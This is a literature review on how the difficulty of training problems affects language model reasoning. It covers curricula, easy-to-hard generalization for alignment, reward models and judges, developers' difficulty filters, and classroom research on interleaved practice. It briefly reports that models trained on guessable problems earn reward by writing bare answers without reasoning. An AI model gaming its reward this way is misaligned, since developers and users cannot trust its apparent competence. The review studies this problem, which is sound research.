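One schedule more than doubled accuracy on Countdown but did much worse than an equal mix on Blocksworld. Parashar and colleagues attribute the Blocksworld failures to too much training on trivial puzzles, where the model learns shortcuts that don't work on harder ones. Their main results use the best of the three settings for each task, which favours the method. The paper also reports two different scores for the equal mix on hard Blocksworld puzzles, 26.3% and 21.1%, so differences of a few points mean little.

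In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from ordering problems by difficulty. They trained six models with up to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems and on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. They compared random order with four curricula, two that started with easy problems and two that started with hard ones, using the same number of updates in every run. On word problems that needed at least 11 steps, GRPO raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 3% to 27% with random order and 28% with an easy-to-hard curriculum. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 87% with either order. Most experiments with DPO have likewise found little benefit from sorting the data.

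The two studies may disagree because their models differed in how well they performed before training. Mordig and colleagues' smallest Llama model already solved 39% of the five-step word problems, the hardest in its training set. Parashar and colleagues' Qwen model solved only 4% of the trivial Blocksworld puzzles and none of the others. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) predicts such a difference. If difficulty rises smoothly, a model that trains on a random mix moves from easier to harder problems without a curriculum, but large gaps in difficulty cause long plateaus. Mordig and colleagues tested only fixed schedules and compared only final accuracy, so a curriculum might still speed up learning, or work better if it adapts to the model.

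### How far to raise the difficulty

Li, Chen and Lu tested an adaptive curriculum. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, choosing problems by their current pass rate. The staged version began with pass rates between 62.5% and 87.5% and moved to a harder range whenever progress stalled. The table shows average test accuracy over three runs, in percent:

| Training | Accuracy |
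|---|---|
| All problems, no selection | 64.4 |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 65.2 |
| Pass rates of 37.5–62.5% throughout | 64.5 |
| Staged, up to pass rates of 25–50% | 65.9 |
| Staged, then 100 updates at 12.5–37.5% | 64.1 |

The staged curriculum beat ordinary GRPO in all three runs, though its average lead was only 1.5 points. It did so even though its checkpoint was chosen without using the test set, while the three other methods were reported at their best test score from any point in training. The drop in the final stage is harder to interpret because the score before it comes from a selected checkpoint and the score after it comes from a fixed point later in training. Some of the drop could therefore reflect selection or longer training instead of difficulty.

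Very small models may do better without the hardest problems at all. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, trained three Qwen2.5 models either on MATH problems of all five official difficulty levels or on levels 1 to 3 only. The easier set took about 45% as many training steps. Test accuracy across all levels, in percent, was:

| Parameters | Levels 1–3 | Levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
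| 0.5 billion | 21.5 | 18.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 38.4 | 36.6 |
| 3 billion | 46.9 | 47.0 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better even on level 5 problems when it had not trained on them, scoring 14.9% rather than 12.5%. Shorter training doesn't explain the advantage, because a random sample of all five levels, the same size as the easier set, gave worse results than the full set. Yadav and colleagues suggest that problems the model almost never solves add noise to the updates. Their reward also covered format, so even groups of answers that were all wrong could have changed the model.

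Training on easy problems could make a small model's first answer more reliable and still reduce the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. This may explain why Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Yadav and colleagues' preference for easy problems, even though both groups trained a Qwen2.5 model on MATH. Yadav and colleagues sorted problems by official level and scored one answer per problem, while Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues sorted them by the trained model's success and allowed 128 attempts.

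## Experiments on transfer from easy training tasks to hard tests

People can reliably check a model's arithmetic, but they may be unable to judge a new proof or a research plan. To train a model for such tasks, developers must either improve how people judge its work or train it on tasks people can judge and hope that the training generalizes to harder ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses both routes and expresses doubt that the main proposals for better judging will work on open-ended research. Easy-to-hard generalization would therefore be very useful for alignment, and two groups reported encouraging results in 2024.

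### Easy labels and hard questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions after giving them either easy or hard examples. Most of their experiments used Llama-2-70B. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college physics, and six of the seven measures of difficulty were human ones, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. They measured how much of the benefit of hard examples a model also gets from easy ones, which they call the supervision gap recovered:

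$$\text{SGR}=\frac{E-U}{H-U}$$

Here $E$ is accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, $H$ is accuracy on hard questions after hard examples, and $U$ is accuracy on hard questions with no examples. If $E$ is 58%, $H$ is 60% and $U$ is 50%, the SGR is 80%. Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70% and 100%.

In some of these experiments, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. In others, the researchers used 160 examples to fit a simple classifier to the model's internal state or to fine-tune a small set of added weights. They think the examples drew out knowledge the model already had. They used equally few hard examples, so the results are weak evidence about what a model could learn from thousands of hard problems.

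Training on easy data can even give better results on hard tests than training on hard data. When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard examples cost twice as much to collect, spending the budget on easy ones gave better results more often than not. Easy data also gave better results on high-school and college science questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are plausible, since experts get up to 40% of some physics questions wrong. Hard preference pairs may also have noisier labels, but label noise explained little of the advantage of easy pairs in the chat experiments.

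The benefit shrank when the examples were much easier than the test. On college questions, the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples in the prompt and 57% with third-grade ones.

### Reward models trained on easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, started from the idea that judging a solution is easier than writing one. They treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained reward models on easy problems only, then used them to choose among a model's solutions to hard ones.

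Their most successful method was weighted voting, which adds up the reward model's scores for all solutions that reach the same answer. In one level 5 problem, a robot travels a kilometre in 2.5 hours and a hallway in 90 seconds, and the model has to find the hallway's length in metres. The wrong answer, 36, came up 139 times, and its scores added up to 11.3. The right answer, 10, came up only 99 times, but its scores added up to 23.7, so weighted voting picked it. The method's advantage over a simple majority vote was larger on hard problems than on easy ones.

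The method also worked for code. A reward model trained on introductory programming problems picked the best of 16 programs for each interview-level problem. This raised the share of problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%.

Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned on easy tasks often failed on hard ones, but their own fine-tuned models transferred fairly well. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.2% on hard problems after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on easy ones and 9.9% after SFT on problems of all difficulty levels. With a second dataset of solutions, the scores were 14.9% and 13.7%. The test had about 260 hard problems, so these differences are only about six and three problems.

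They also trained the models further with DPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO. The table shows accuracy in percent for the two sets of solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath:

| | PRM800K, easy tests | PRM800K, hard tests | MetaMath, easy tests | MetaMath, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on easy problems | 28.2 | 12.2 | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| then DPO on easy problems | 42.0 | 12.2 | 53.8 | 16.0 |
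| then PPO on easy problems | 42.0 | 14.1 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| then PPO on all problems | 45.4 | 14.9 | 53.8 | 16.0 |

Preference training with DPO greatly improved accuracy on easy problems without lowering it on hard ones, though very little of the gain carried over to the hard problems. The two solutions in each training pair were easy to tell apart, because the chosen one had to be right, the rejected one had to be wrong, and the reward model had to score the chosen one higher. But the models still had room to improve on easy problems, since they initially solved only 28% or 44% of those in the test set. Sun and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the best validation score, which would hide any later decline.

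The evidence that reward models trained on easy problems can guide further training on hard ones is weaker than the evidence from voting. Extending PPO from easy problems to all problems raised the hard score by less than a point, or about two problems. Extending DPO in the same way on MetaMath reduced the hard score to 10.7%, below the 14.9% from SFT alone.

### Difficulty measured by thousands of models

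In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026) estimated difficulty from other language models' published test results rather than from human ratings. They used six datasets, namely ARC, GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and MuSR (long stories such as murder mysteries). Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered the questions in each dataset.

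They estimated difficulty with item response theory, which exam boards use to compare questions and students. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P(r_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a question in place of one of the two answers. If every model answers every question, the resulting order is the same as sorting questions by the share of models that got them wrong. More complex versions gave odd results, such as placing questions that no model could answer in the middle of the scale.

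These estimates had little to do with human measures of difficulty. On a scale from −1 to 1, most rank correlations between the two were weaker than 0.3:

| Dataset | Human measure | Correlation with model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Length of answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Length of question | 0.42 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Length of answer | −0.13 |
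| MMLU-Pro | Length of answer | −0.28 |

A third-grade question about pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest tenth of ARC, and three large models got it wrong. All three correctly answered a college-level question about classifying an enzyme, which was in the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro. The MATH figures may understate the usual agreement, because Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 problems, which people had judged the hardest.

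In one study, researchers divided each dataset into ten equal bins by difficulty, then fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Transfer was strongest between neighbouring bins and weakened with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest bin helped with nearby bins, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the scale upwards. Training on the hardest bins of BBH made models worse at easy questions, so transfer can fail from hard to easy as well as from easy to hard.

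The pattern was less clear on other datasets. Training on ARC changed almost nothing. Training on GSM8K helped Qwen models at several difficulty levels but did little for Llama models.

Some of the losses may come from the fine-tuning itself. Training on the solutions supplied with MATH lowered every model's score, so Kordi and colleagues replaced many of those solutions with correct ones written by models. Each bin was also small, with about 76 questions for MuSR and 132 for GSM8K, and the models trained on it for five passes. Test answers were limited to 256 tokens, which is short for a level 5 MATH solution, so a change in answer length could also have changed the score.

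These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the losses may not carry over to preference training, which usually limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

### How far the results conflict

The three studies differ in most of the choices that could affect transfer:

| | Hase and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds it difficult | Mostly people | People | Models |
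| Training | Prompts, classifiers and light fine-tuning | SFT, reward models, DPO and PPO | Full fine-tuning |
| Gap in difficulty | Up to third grade to college | MATH levels 1–3 to levels 4–5 | Up to nine bins |
| Main comparison | Training on hard data | Training on all levels, or before reinforcement learning | No training |

How hard people find a question is only weakly related to how hard models find it, so a set of questions that people find easy contains many that models find hard. Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies therefore overestimated transfer from easy to hard tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues found similar transfer with their one model-based measure of difficulty. Human difficulty is more relevant to alignment, because the limit there is what people can label. Model difficulty is more relevant to whether training a model on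 tasks it has mastered weakens its other skills.

The same result can also look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. Suppose a model scores 50 on hard questions before training and 45 after training on either easy or hard data. The SGR is $(-5)/(-5)$, or 100%, because easy and hard data led to the same score, even though both made the model worse than no training.

The studies agree that transfer weakens as the gap grows. Hiss and colleagues' arithmetic experiment suggests that this also holds for preference training. Besides the runs on shorter saturated problems, they trained the model on saturated problems from the same range as the test. The table shows accuracy on the test in percent, with answers ranked by the model's certainty for DPO and the ranking loss:

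| | Problems from the test's range | Shorter problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| SFT | 19.4 | 14.6 |
| DPO | 16.3 | 13.9 |
| Ranking loss | 29.3 | 22.4 |

In Hiss and colleagues' results, shorter problems gave smaller gains with every method, but none of them lowered accuracy.

Reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a model trained on Rubik's Cubes one turn from solved could solve 33% of cubes two turns away but only 12% of those five turns away. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models, each on a single level of MATH, and report that those trained on easy levels struggled with harder ones. In the 2025 version, a model trained on level 1 scored 97.5% on level 1 and 32.5% on level 5. Most of that drop could reflect harder questions,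 since an untrained model would also do worse on level 5. The models in the 2026 version averaged between 78.6% and 80.1% across all five levels, so the choice of training level made little difference overall.

### Reward models and judges on harder problems

If people label only easy tasks, a reward model trained on those labels still has to be accurate on harder ones. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that process reward models trained on GSM8K or MATH are less accurate on AIME-level problems.

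Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested how such errors affect reinforcement learning. They built a judge from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that, without seeing the answer key, estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They used these estimates as rewards to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH problems from levels 3 to 5. The trained model's score on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from the answer key.

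The judge was less reliable on the 1,758 training problems that the smaller model mostly failed. It gave answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Training on these problems alone led to a score of 74.1% when the judge provided the rewards and 75.3% when the answer key did, a difference small enough to be chance. Scoring some wrong answers above right ones harms GRPO training. Overconfidence does not necessarily do so, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any error that is the same for every answer in the group.

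A judge can become less useful on hard problems even if it is just as good at spotting wrong answers. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. If 90% of a model's answers are right, fewer than 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 17% are right, 45% of the accepted answers are wrong. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that judges also reject more right answers as problems get harder, with no consistent change in how well they catch wrong ones. If the judge accepted only 60% of right answers in the 17% case, 55% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

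A flawed argument can still reach the right result, so checking the final answer doesn't remove the problem. *PRIME* (2026) tested judges on 2,530 difficult problems in mathematics and engineering and found that they often missed such flaws. Judges that were more accurate on this test also produced better results when used in reinforcement learning.

Labels from easy tasks can also fail to specify what the judge should look for. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal state to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then tested it on harder tasks, alongside methods that use no labels. When they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods' accuracy at picking the correct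 solution fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, the classifier had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones. It ranked 87% of pairs correctly with a 70-billion-parameter model but 67% with an 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would give 50%.

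## What model developers report about difficulty and reasoning losses

Developers' own reports cover larger models and longer training runs than most of the experiments discussed so far. Early reports record how preference training changed scores on standard tests, and recent ones describe which problems developers leave out of reinforcement learning. None measures a loss of reasoning and traces it to easy prompts, but many explain why a developer drops or keeps such prompts.

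### InstructGPT's losses

When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human preferences to make InstructGPT, the model got worse on several public tests, which OpenAI called an "alignment tax". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports losses on SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on French-to-English translation. Of these, only DROP comes close to testing mathematical reasoning, because its questions often need arithmetic.

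OpenAI mixed in updates that made ordinary pretraining text more probable, which reduced the losses on every test without making people like the answers less. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. OpenAI also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. That lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

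The model may have lost skills it was rarely trained on. In the reward model's training data, 45.6% of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, while only 2.6% asked a question about a supplied text, as SQuAD and DROP do. Easy prompts could also have contributed, since OpenAI didn't compare them with hard ones. But OpenAI recovered much of the lost accuracy by adding pretraining text, without removing any easy prompts.

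### GPT-4's exam scores and calibration

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams barely changed, from 73.7% before RLHF to 74.0% after it. Scores on some exams changed much more. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. The six mathematics exams together rose from 53.9% to 55.0%.

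Sorting the exams by the first score gives a more suggestive pattern:

| Score before RLHF | Exams | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 13 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Below 80% | 15 | 59.2 | 61.8 |

After preference training, GPT-4 scored slightly lower on the exams it was already good at and higher on the others. Chance would produce some of this, because a model that does unusually well on an exam the first time will tend to do less well the second time. The comparison is also based on the difficulty of the exams, not of the training prompts. OpenAI published nothing about how it built the training data, so outsiders can't check whether easy prompts contributed.

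RLHF damaged GPT-4's calibration. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. The pretrained model came close to this on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. After post-training, its confidence was a much poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy scores alone would not show this loss, which matters for methods that rely on a model's certainty, such as the one Hiss and colleagues used to rank correct answers.

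### Dynamic sampling in DAPO

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that uses "dynamic sampling" to filter problems during training. The model writes 16 answers to each problem. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the problem gives GRPO no signal, so the system discards it for that step and keeps drawing new ones until it has a full batch of 512.

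The developers cite efficiency and stability, not a concern that easy problems harm other skills. As the model improves, it solves more problems on every attempt, so fewer problems in each batch contribute to the update. If half of a 512-problem batch gave no signal, the update would rest on 256 problems, and its random error would be about 40% larger relative to the size of the update. Filling the batch with 512 problems that do give a signal would then take about 1,024 problems, doubling the number of answers the model has to write.

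Plain GRPO brought Qwen2.5-32B to 30% on AIME 2024. Four other changes to the training method raised this to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. That last gain of eight points is the largest from any of the five changes, though it amounts to only two or three of the 30 questions. With dynamic sampling, the model also reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates. Since dynamic sampling was added last, the gain shows only what it adds to the other four changes. Bae and colleagues gained only one point from the same kind of filter on a much smaller model. Both filters also removed problems that the model always failed, so neither result isolates the effect of removing easy ones.

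*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favourable result for dynamic sampling. Accuracy peaked after about 75 steps, and dynamic sampling then held back further improvement while using more compute. The paper suggests that dynamic sampling's filter can remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only bad ones to learn from. But the filter in *DAPO* can't do this, because it keeps or discards whole groups of answers. Either the explanation is wrong or the experiment tested a different filter.

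### Filters before training

Other developers filter their problems before training starts. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows how much data this can remove. Two models that had learned from DeepSeek's R1 attempted each mathematics problem 16 times and each coding problem 8 times. The developers then dropped every problem that a model always or never solved. These are the shares in percent:

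| Model and subject | Never solved | Always solved | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, mathematics | 21.4 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| 32 billion parameters, mathematics | 20.7 | 42.0 | 37.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, code | 28.0 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
| 32 billion parameters, code | 17.1 | 45.4 | 37.6 |

The larger model got every attempt right on nearly twice as many of the coding problems as the smaller one, so a developer who reuses a dataset for a stronger model has to filter it again. The filter also misses many easy problems. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has only a 44% chance of getting it right in all 16 attempts, so most such problems stay in the mathematics set.

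Mistral AI filtered far more strictly. *Magistral* (2025) describes how the company reduced 501,000 checkable mathematics problems to 38,000 in two passes:

1. An older model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each problem 16 times. Mistral removed the problems it never solved and those it solved very often.
2. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model on what was left and had it attempt the whole original collection, again 16 times per problem. The company then removed the easiest problems and those still unsolved.

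The second pass kept hard problems that the older model would have marked as impossible. Mistral also dropped problems where most of the stronger model's answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key, since the key was probably wrong. As training went on, it removed problems that the model had completely solved and added harder ones. Mistral said it wanted a set "neither too easy nor too hard for the model to learn from", but gave no figure for either limit. If the final set worked better than the original would have, removing problems with wrong answer keys could explain part of the improvement.

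Several other reports describe different rules. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers a general reasoning model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and *Kimi-Dev* (2025) covers a Moonshot model that repairs software. *AgentOmnia* (2026) and *VeriGraph* (2026) describe agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes a chat model that learns from the scores of a judge applying written criteria.

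| Report | Problems kept | Reason for leaving out easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 1 to 15 right answers in 16, checked at every step | No training signal |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | At least one right and one wrong answer | No training signal |
| *Magistral* | Neither the easiest nor the unsolved | Too easy to learn from |
| Du and colleagues | All but the most trivial, drawn more often the more the model fails | More practice where the model is weak |
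| *Kimi-Dev* | At least one right answer in 16, with unsolved problems added later | None, as it has no upper limit |
| *AgentOmnia* | 0–80% solved, spread evenly | To match the tasks to the model's ability |
| *VeriGraph* | 10–80% solved | To avoid "reward-collapse" |
| *QUBRIC* | 20–50% solved | Little training signal |

The limits are less precise than they seem when the model makes only a few attempts at each prompt. *VeriGraph* uses eight, so its 10–80% range in practice means one to six correct answers. It excludes a prompt that the model solves seven times out of eight, although that prompt would still give GRPO a training signal.

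### Harm, savings and stability

Of the reasons in the table, only *VeriGraph*'s sounds like a claim of harm. It refers to a well-known "reward-collapse phenomenon" on prompts that are either saturated or unsolvable. Since it applies the term to both kinds of prompt, it may mean only that every response in a group gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

Du and colleagues remove easy prompts whose answers the model can guess, because it can earn the reward on them without learning to reason. The geometry problem on which a small Qwen model learned to write a bare number illustrates this risk. Not every saturated prompt is guessable, since a model may solve a problem every time by sound reasoning. Du and colleagues sample the remaining prompts in proportion to their failure rates, so a problem the model solves 90% of the time comes up one ninth as often as one it solves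 10% of the time. Easy problems therefore stay in the mix but take up little of the training.

Some developers deliberately keep easier material in training. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a report on an open model for mathematics, warns that training only on problems with low success rates may lead a model away from reasoning that already works, and argues for including examples that reinforce what the model knows to keep training from diverging. The worry is reasonable, since Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues' models forgot easier problems during long training on hard ones. *AgentOmnia* instead guards against drift by taking 10–20% of its reinforcement learning tasks from data the model had already seen in SFT.

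*QUBRIC* found that removing its difficulty filter lowered the model's score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts by 6.8 points. A harder range, 10–30%, gave the weakest results of the ranges tested, but it also left only 3,500 examples instead of about 8,000. The paper concludes that using a filter matters more than where its limits are set. This comparison is the closest to preference training because a judge scores the answers, but it measures chat quality. Removing the filter let in both easy and very hard prompts, and the paper describes the very hard ones as especially noisy.

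### How much weight a published recipe can bear

Filtering problems by difficulty takes a lot of computing. Mistral's two passes of 16 attempts at about 500,000 problems come to roughly 16 million solutions, so the company must have expected a real benefit. Many teams filter in similar ways, which is fair evidence that saturated problems are a poor use of computing in RLVR. The evidence is weaker than the number of reports suggests, because developers read each other's papers and copy what seems to work.

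A training recipe is poor evidence about causes because developers change the data, the reward and the training settings together. *DAPO* warns that even small changes to data or settings can produce large differences in the result. Developers also seldom publish failed runs, where harm from easy problems would be easiest to see. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, shows its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 improving steadily over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. Each point on the mathematics and coding curves averages three neighbouring checkpoints, which would smooth out a brief drop.

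Scores can also fall when easy problems are filtered out. Mistral trained its 24-billion-parameter model, Magistral Small, by SFT on a larger model's solutions to problems of mixed difficulty, and then by reinforcement learning with easy problems removed. *Magistral* reports that reinforcement learning raised the model's first-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 from 65.4% to 70.7%, while its accuracy by majority vote over 64 answers fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. The drop may be due to chance, because it amounts to two questions out of 30 and the majority-vote score on AIME 2025 stayed at 76.7%. If the drop is real, saturated problems are an unlikely cause.

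### Olmo 3's preference pairs

Developers choose response pairs as well as prompts for preference training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues looked for pairs that are easy to tell apart, and found that a high contrast between the two responses was critical for improvement with DPO. They built the pairs for the reasoning version by delta learning, which treats a stronger model's response as preferred over a weaker model's. For the chat version, they combined such pairs with others that a GPT model had judged. Each kind improved different skills, and the mixture did better than either kind alone.

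Olmo 3's recipe supports using easy preference pairs but provides little evidence about easy prompts, so it doesn't contradict the reinforcement learning filters that remove easy prompts.

The team also limited how much the chat model could learn from DPO to write longer answers. The two responses differed in length by more than 538 tokens in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and by more than 564 tokens in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs. Controlling for length made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its benchmark scores after DPO. After reinforcement learning, however, the length-controlled model performed better than the other model, and its training had progressed more reliably. A drop in scores right after preference training may therefore be temporary, but most experiments that sort preference data by difficulty don't train the model beyond that point.

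## Research on human learning from practice and errors

A test taken right after training can mislead both teachers and AI developers. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well people do during practice, from learning, which is what they can still do later or in a new setting. In their experiments, people often learn less from practice that feels easy than from harder practice, and making mistakes can help them learn. Both findings hold only under certain conditions, some of which have no counterpart in preference training.

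### Desirable difficulties

The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that slow people down during practice but help them remember and use what they learned. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) gives four examples: varying the conditions of practice, mixing topics, spacing out sessions, and testing oneself instead of rereading. In one experiment it describes, children threw beanbags at a target they couldn't see as they threw. Half practised at a single distance, and the other half at nearer and farther distances. On a later test at that single distance, the children who had never practised at it did better.

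Bjork and Bjork explain such results with two kinds of memory strength. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall something now, and it determines current performance. Storage strength is how firmly the memory is connected to everything else the person knows. They add in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction* (2023) that practice builds less storage strength when retrieval strength is already high. For example, repeating a phone number right after reading it helps little compared with working to recall it an hour later. Practising something that is already fully accessible teaches little or nothing.

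In *Interleaving Retrieval Practice Promotes Science Learning*, Sana and Yan tested whether mixing concepts in quizzes helps students learn science. They gave 155 students in grades 9 to 12 a short quiz in class every week for four weeks, with questions either grouped by concept or mixed. Students scored slightly lower on the mixed quizzes (55% compared with 59%, according to *Mix It Up*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science), but they later remembered more from them. A month after the last quiz, they correctly answered 63% of questions on concepts from the mixed quizzes, 54% on concepts from the grouped quizzes, and 47% on concepts that no quiz had covered.

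The grouped quizzes still taught the students something. When psychologists find that easy practice lowers retention, they usually mean compared with harder practice, not with no practice. Similarly, saturated problems under GRPO waste training time but don't directly damage the model.

People and language models forget for different reasons. People forget as time passes, and spacing out practice works partly because it lets them forget a little before they practise again. A language model's weights don't change between updates, so it forgets only when training on something else changes them. Qin and colleagues found that their vision-language model did worse the longer they waited before bringing back problems it had solved, which is the opposite of a spacing benefit.

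### Interleaved mathematics practice in schools

Mathematics assignments usually group problems by method, so a student who has just solved one problem about parabolas can solve the next in the same way. In interleaved practice, neighbouring problems need different methods, so the student has to work out which one to use. Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues tested interleaved practice with 787 seventh-grade students in 54 Florida classes in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2019). For four months, randomly chosen classes did mostly interleaved assignments while the others did mostly grouped ones. All the classes practised the same problems and completed a review assignment.

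The funder reports in *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* that the interleaved classes scored 61% on an unannounced test a month later and the other classes scored 38%, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, judged that the trial met its standards without reservations.

Later trials found smaller effects. Matlen, in *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, reports preliminary results from a replication in eight US school districts. Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of Desirable Difficulties*, tested a year of interleaved practice in Nigerian primary schools. Positive effects in the table favour interleaving.

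| Trial | Students | Time before the test | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohrer and colleagues | 787 | One month after practice | 0.83 |
| Matlen | 813 | Four weeks after practice | 0.18 |
| Kremer and colleagues, end of term | 687 | 29 to 39 days after a topic's introduction, on average | 0.28 |
| Kremer and colleagues, end of year | 687 | 145 days after a topic's introduction, on average | 0.03 |

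Matlen's result just missed statistical significance, and its confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.37, well below Rohrer and colleagues' estimate. The replication used an online platform and covered more varied schools, so the original effect may have depended on its setting.

Kremer and colleagues would have expected a year-end effect of 0.24 based on the gains at the end of each term. The confidence interval for the year-end effect, from −0.28 to 0.34, includes that figure, so they can't rule out a moderate lasting benefit. But a direct comparison suggests that the effect did shrink (p = 0.02). All the schools held weekly revision lessons and regular tests, which may have given the students with grouped practice enough review to catch up.

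Interleaving helped weaker students most. In the end-of-term tests, the effect was 0.54 for students one standard deviation below the average and 0.16 for those one standard deviation above it. At the end of the year, scores at the 90th percentile were 0.33 standard deviations lower in the interleaved classes. The larger benefit for weaker students is surprising, because Bjork and Bjork warn that a difficulty becomes undesirable when learners lack the knowledge to overcome it. Most of the mixed-in problems came from recent lessons, so weaker students may have known enough to attempt them.

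A physics experiment fits the warning better. In *Interleaved practice in physics benefits from collaboration*, Danzglock, Berger and Hänze taught 376 upper secondary students how charged particles move in electric and magnetic fields. Interleaving made no overall difference immediately after practice and lowered scores eight weeks later. Students who worked on interleaved problems together did best on both tests, perhaps because sharing the work made the difficulty manageable.

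These trials changed the order of the problems but kept the problems almost the same, so they provide little evidence about whether to remove easy ones. Developers usually shuffle training data, which already resembles interleaving. The closest equivalent to grouped practice is a curriculum that finishes one level of difficulty before starting the next. Parashar and colleagues found that such a curriculum did much worse than an equal mix on Blocksworld but better on Countdown, so the school results don't reliably apply even to this closest equivalent.

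### The expertise reversal effect

Instruction that helps beginners can hinder experts, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, reviews experiments in which a teaching method that worked best for novices became less effective, or worse than the alternative, for people who knew more.

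The usual explanation for why worked examples help beginners more than experts involves working memory, the small amount of information a person can consciously handle at once. A beginner without guidance fills it by searching for a solution, while a worked example shows the steps and leaves room to understand them. An expert already knows the steps, so checking the example against that knowledge uses working memory without adding anything.

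The table gives three results from Kalyuga's review, in standard deviations. A positive effect means that the method with more guidance, named first in each row, worked better.

| Subject | Methods compared | Novices | More expert learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical wiring, fault-finding test | Diagram with text or diagram alone | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Coordinate geometry | Worked examples or problem solving | 1.20 | −0.36 |
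| Electrical circuits | Example then problem, or problem then example | 0.33 | −0.37 |

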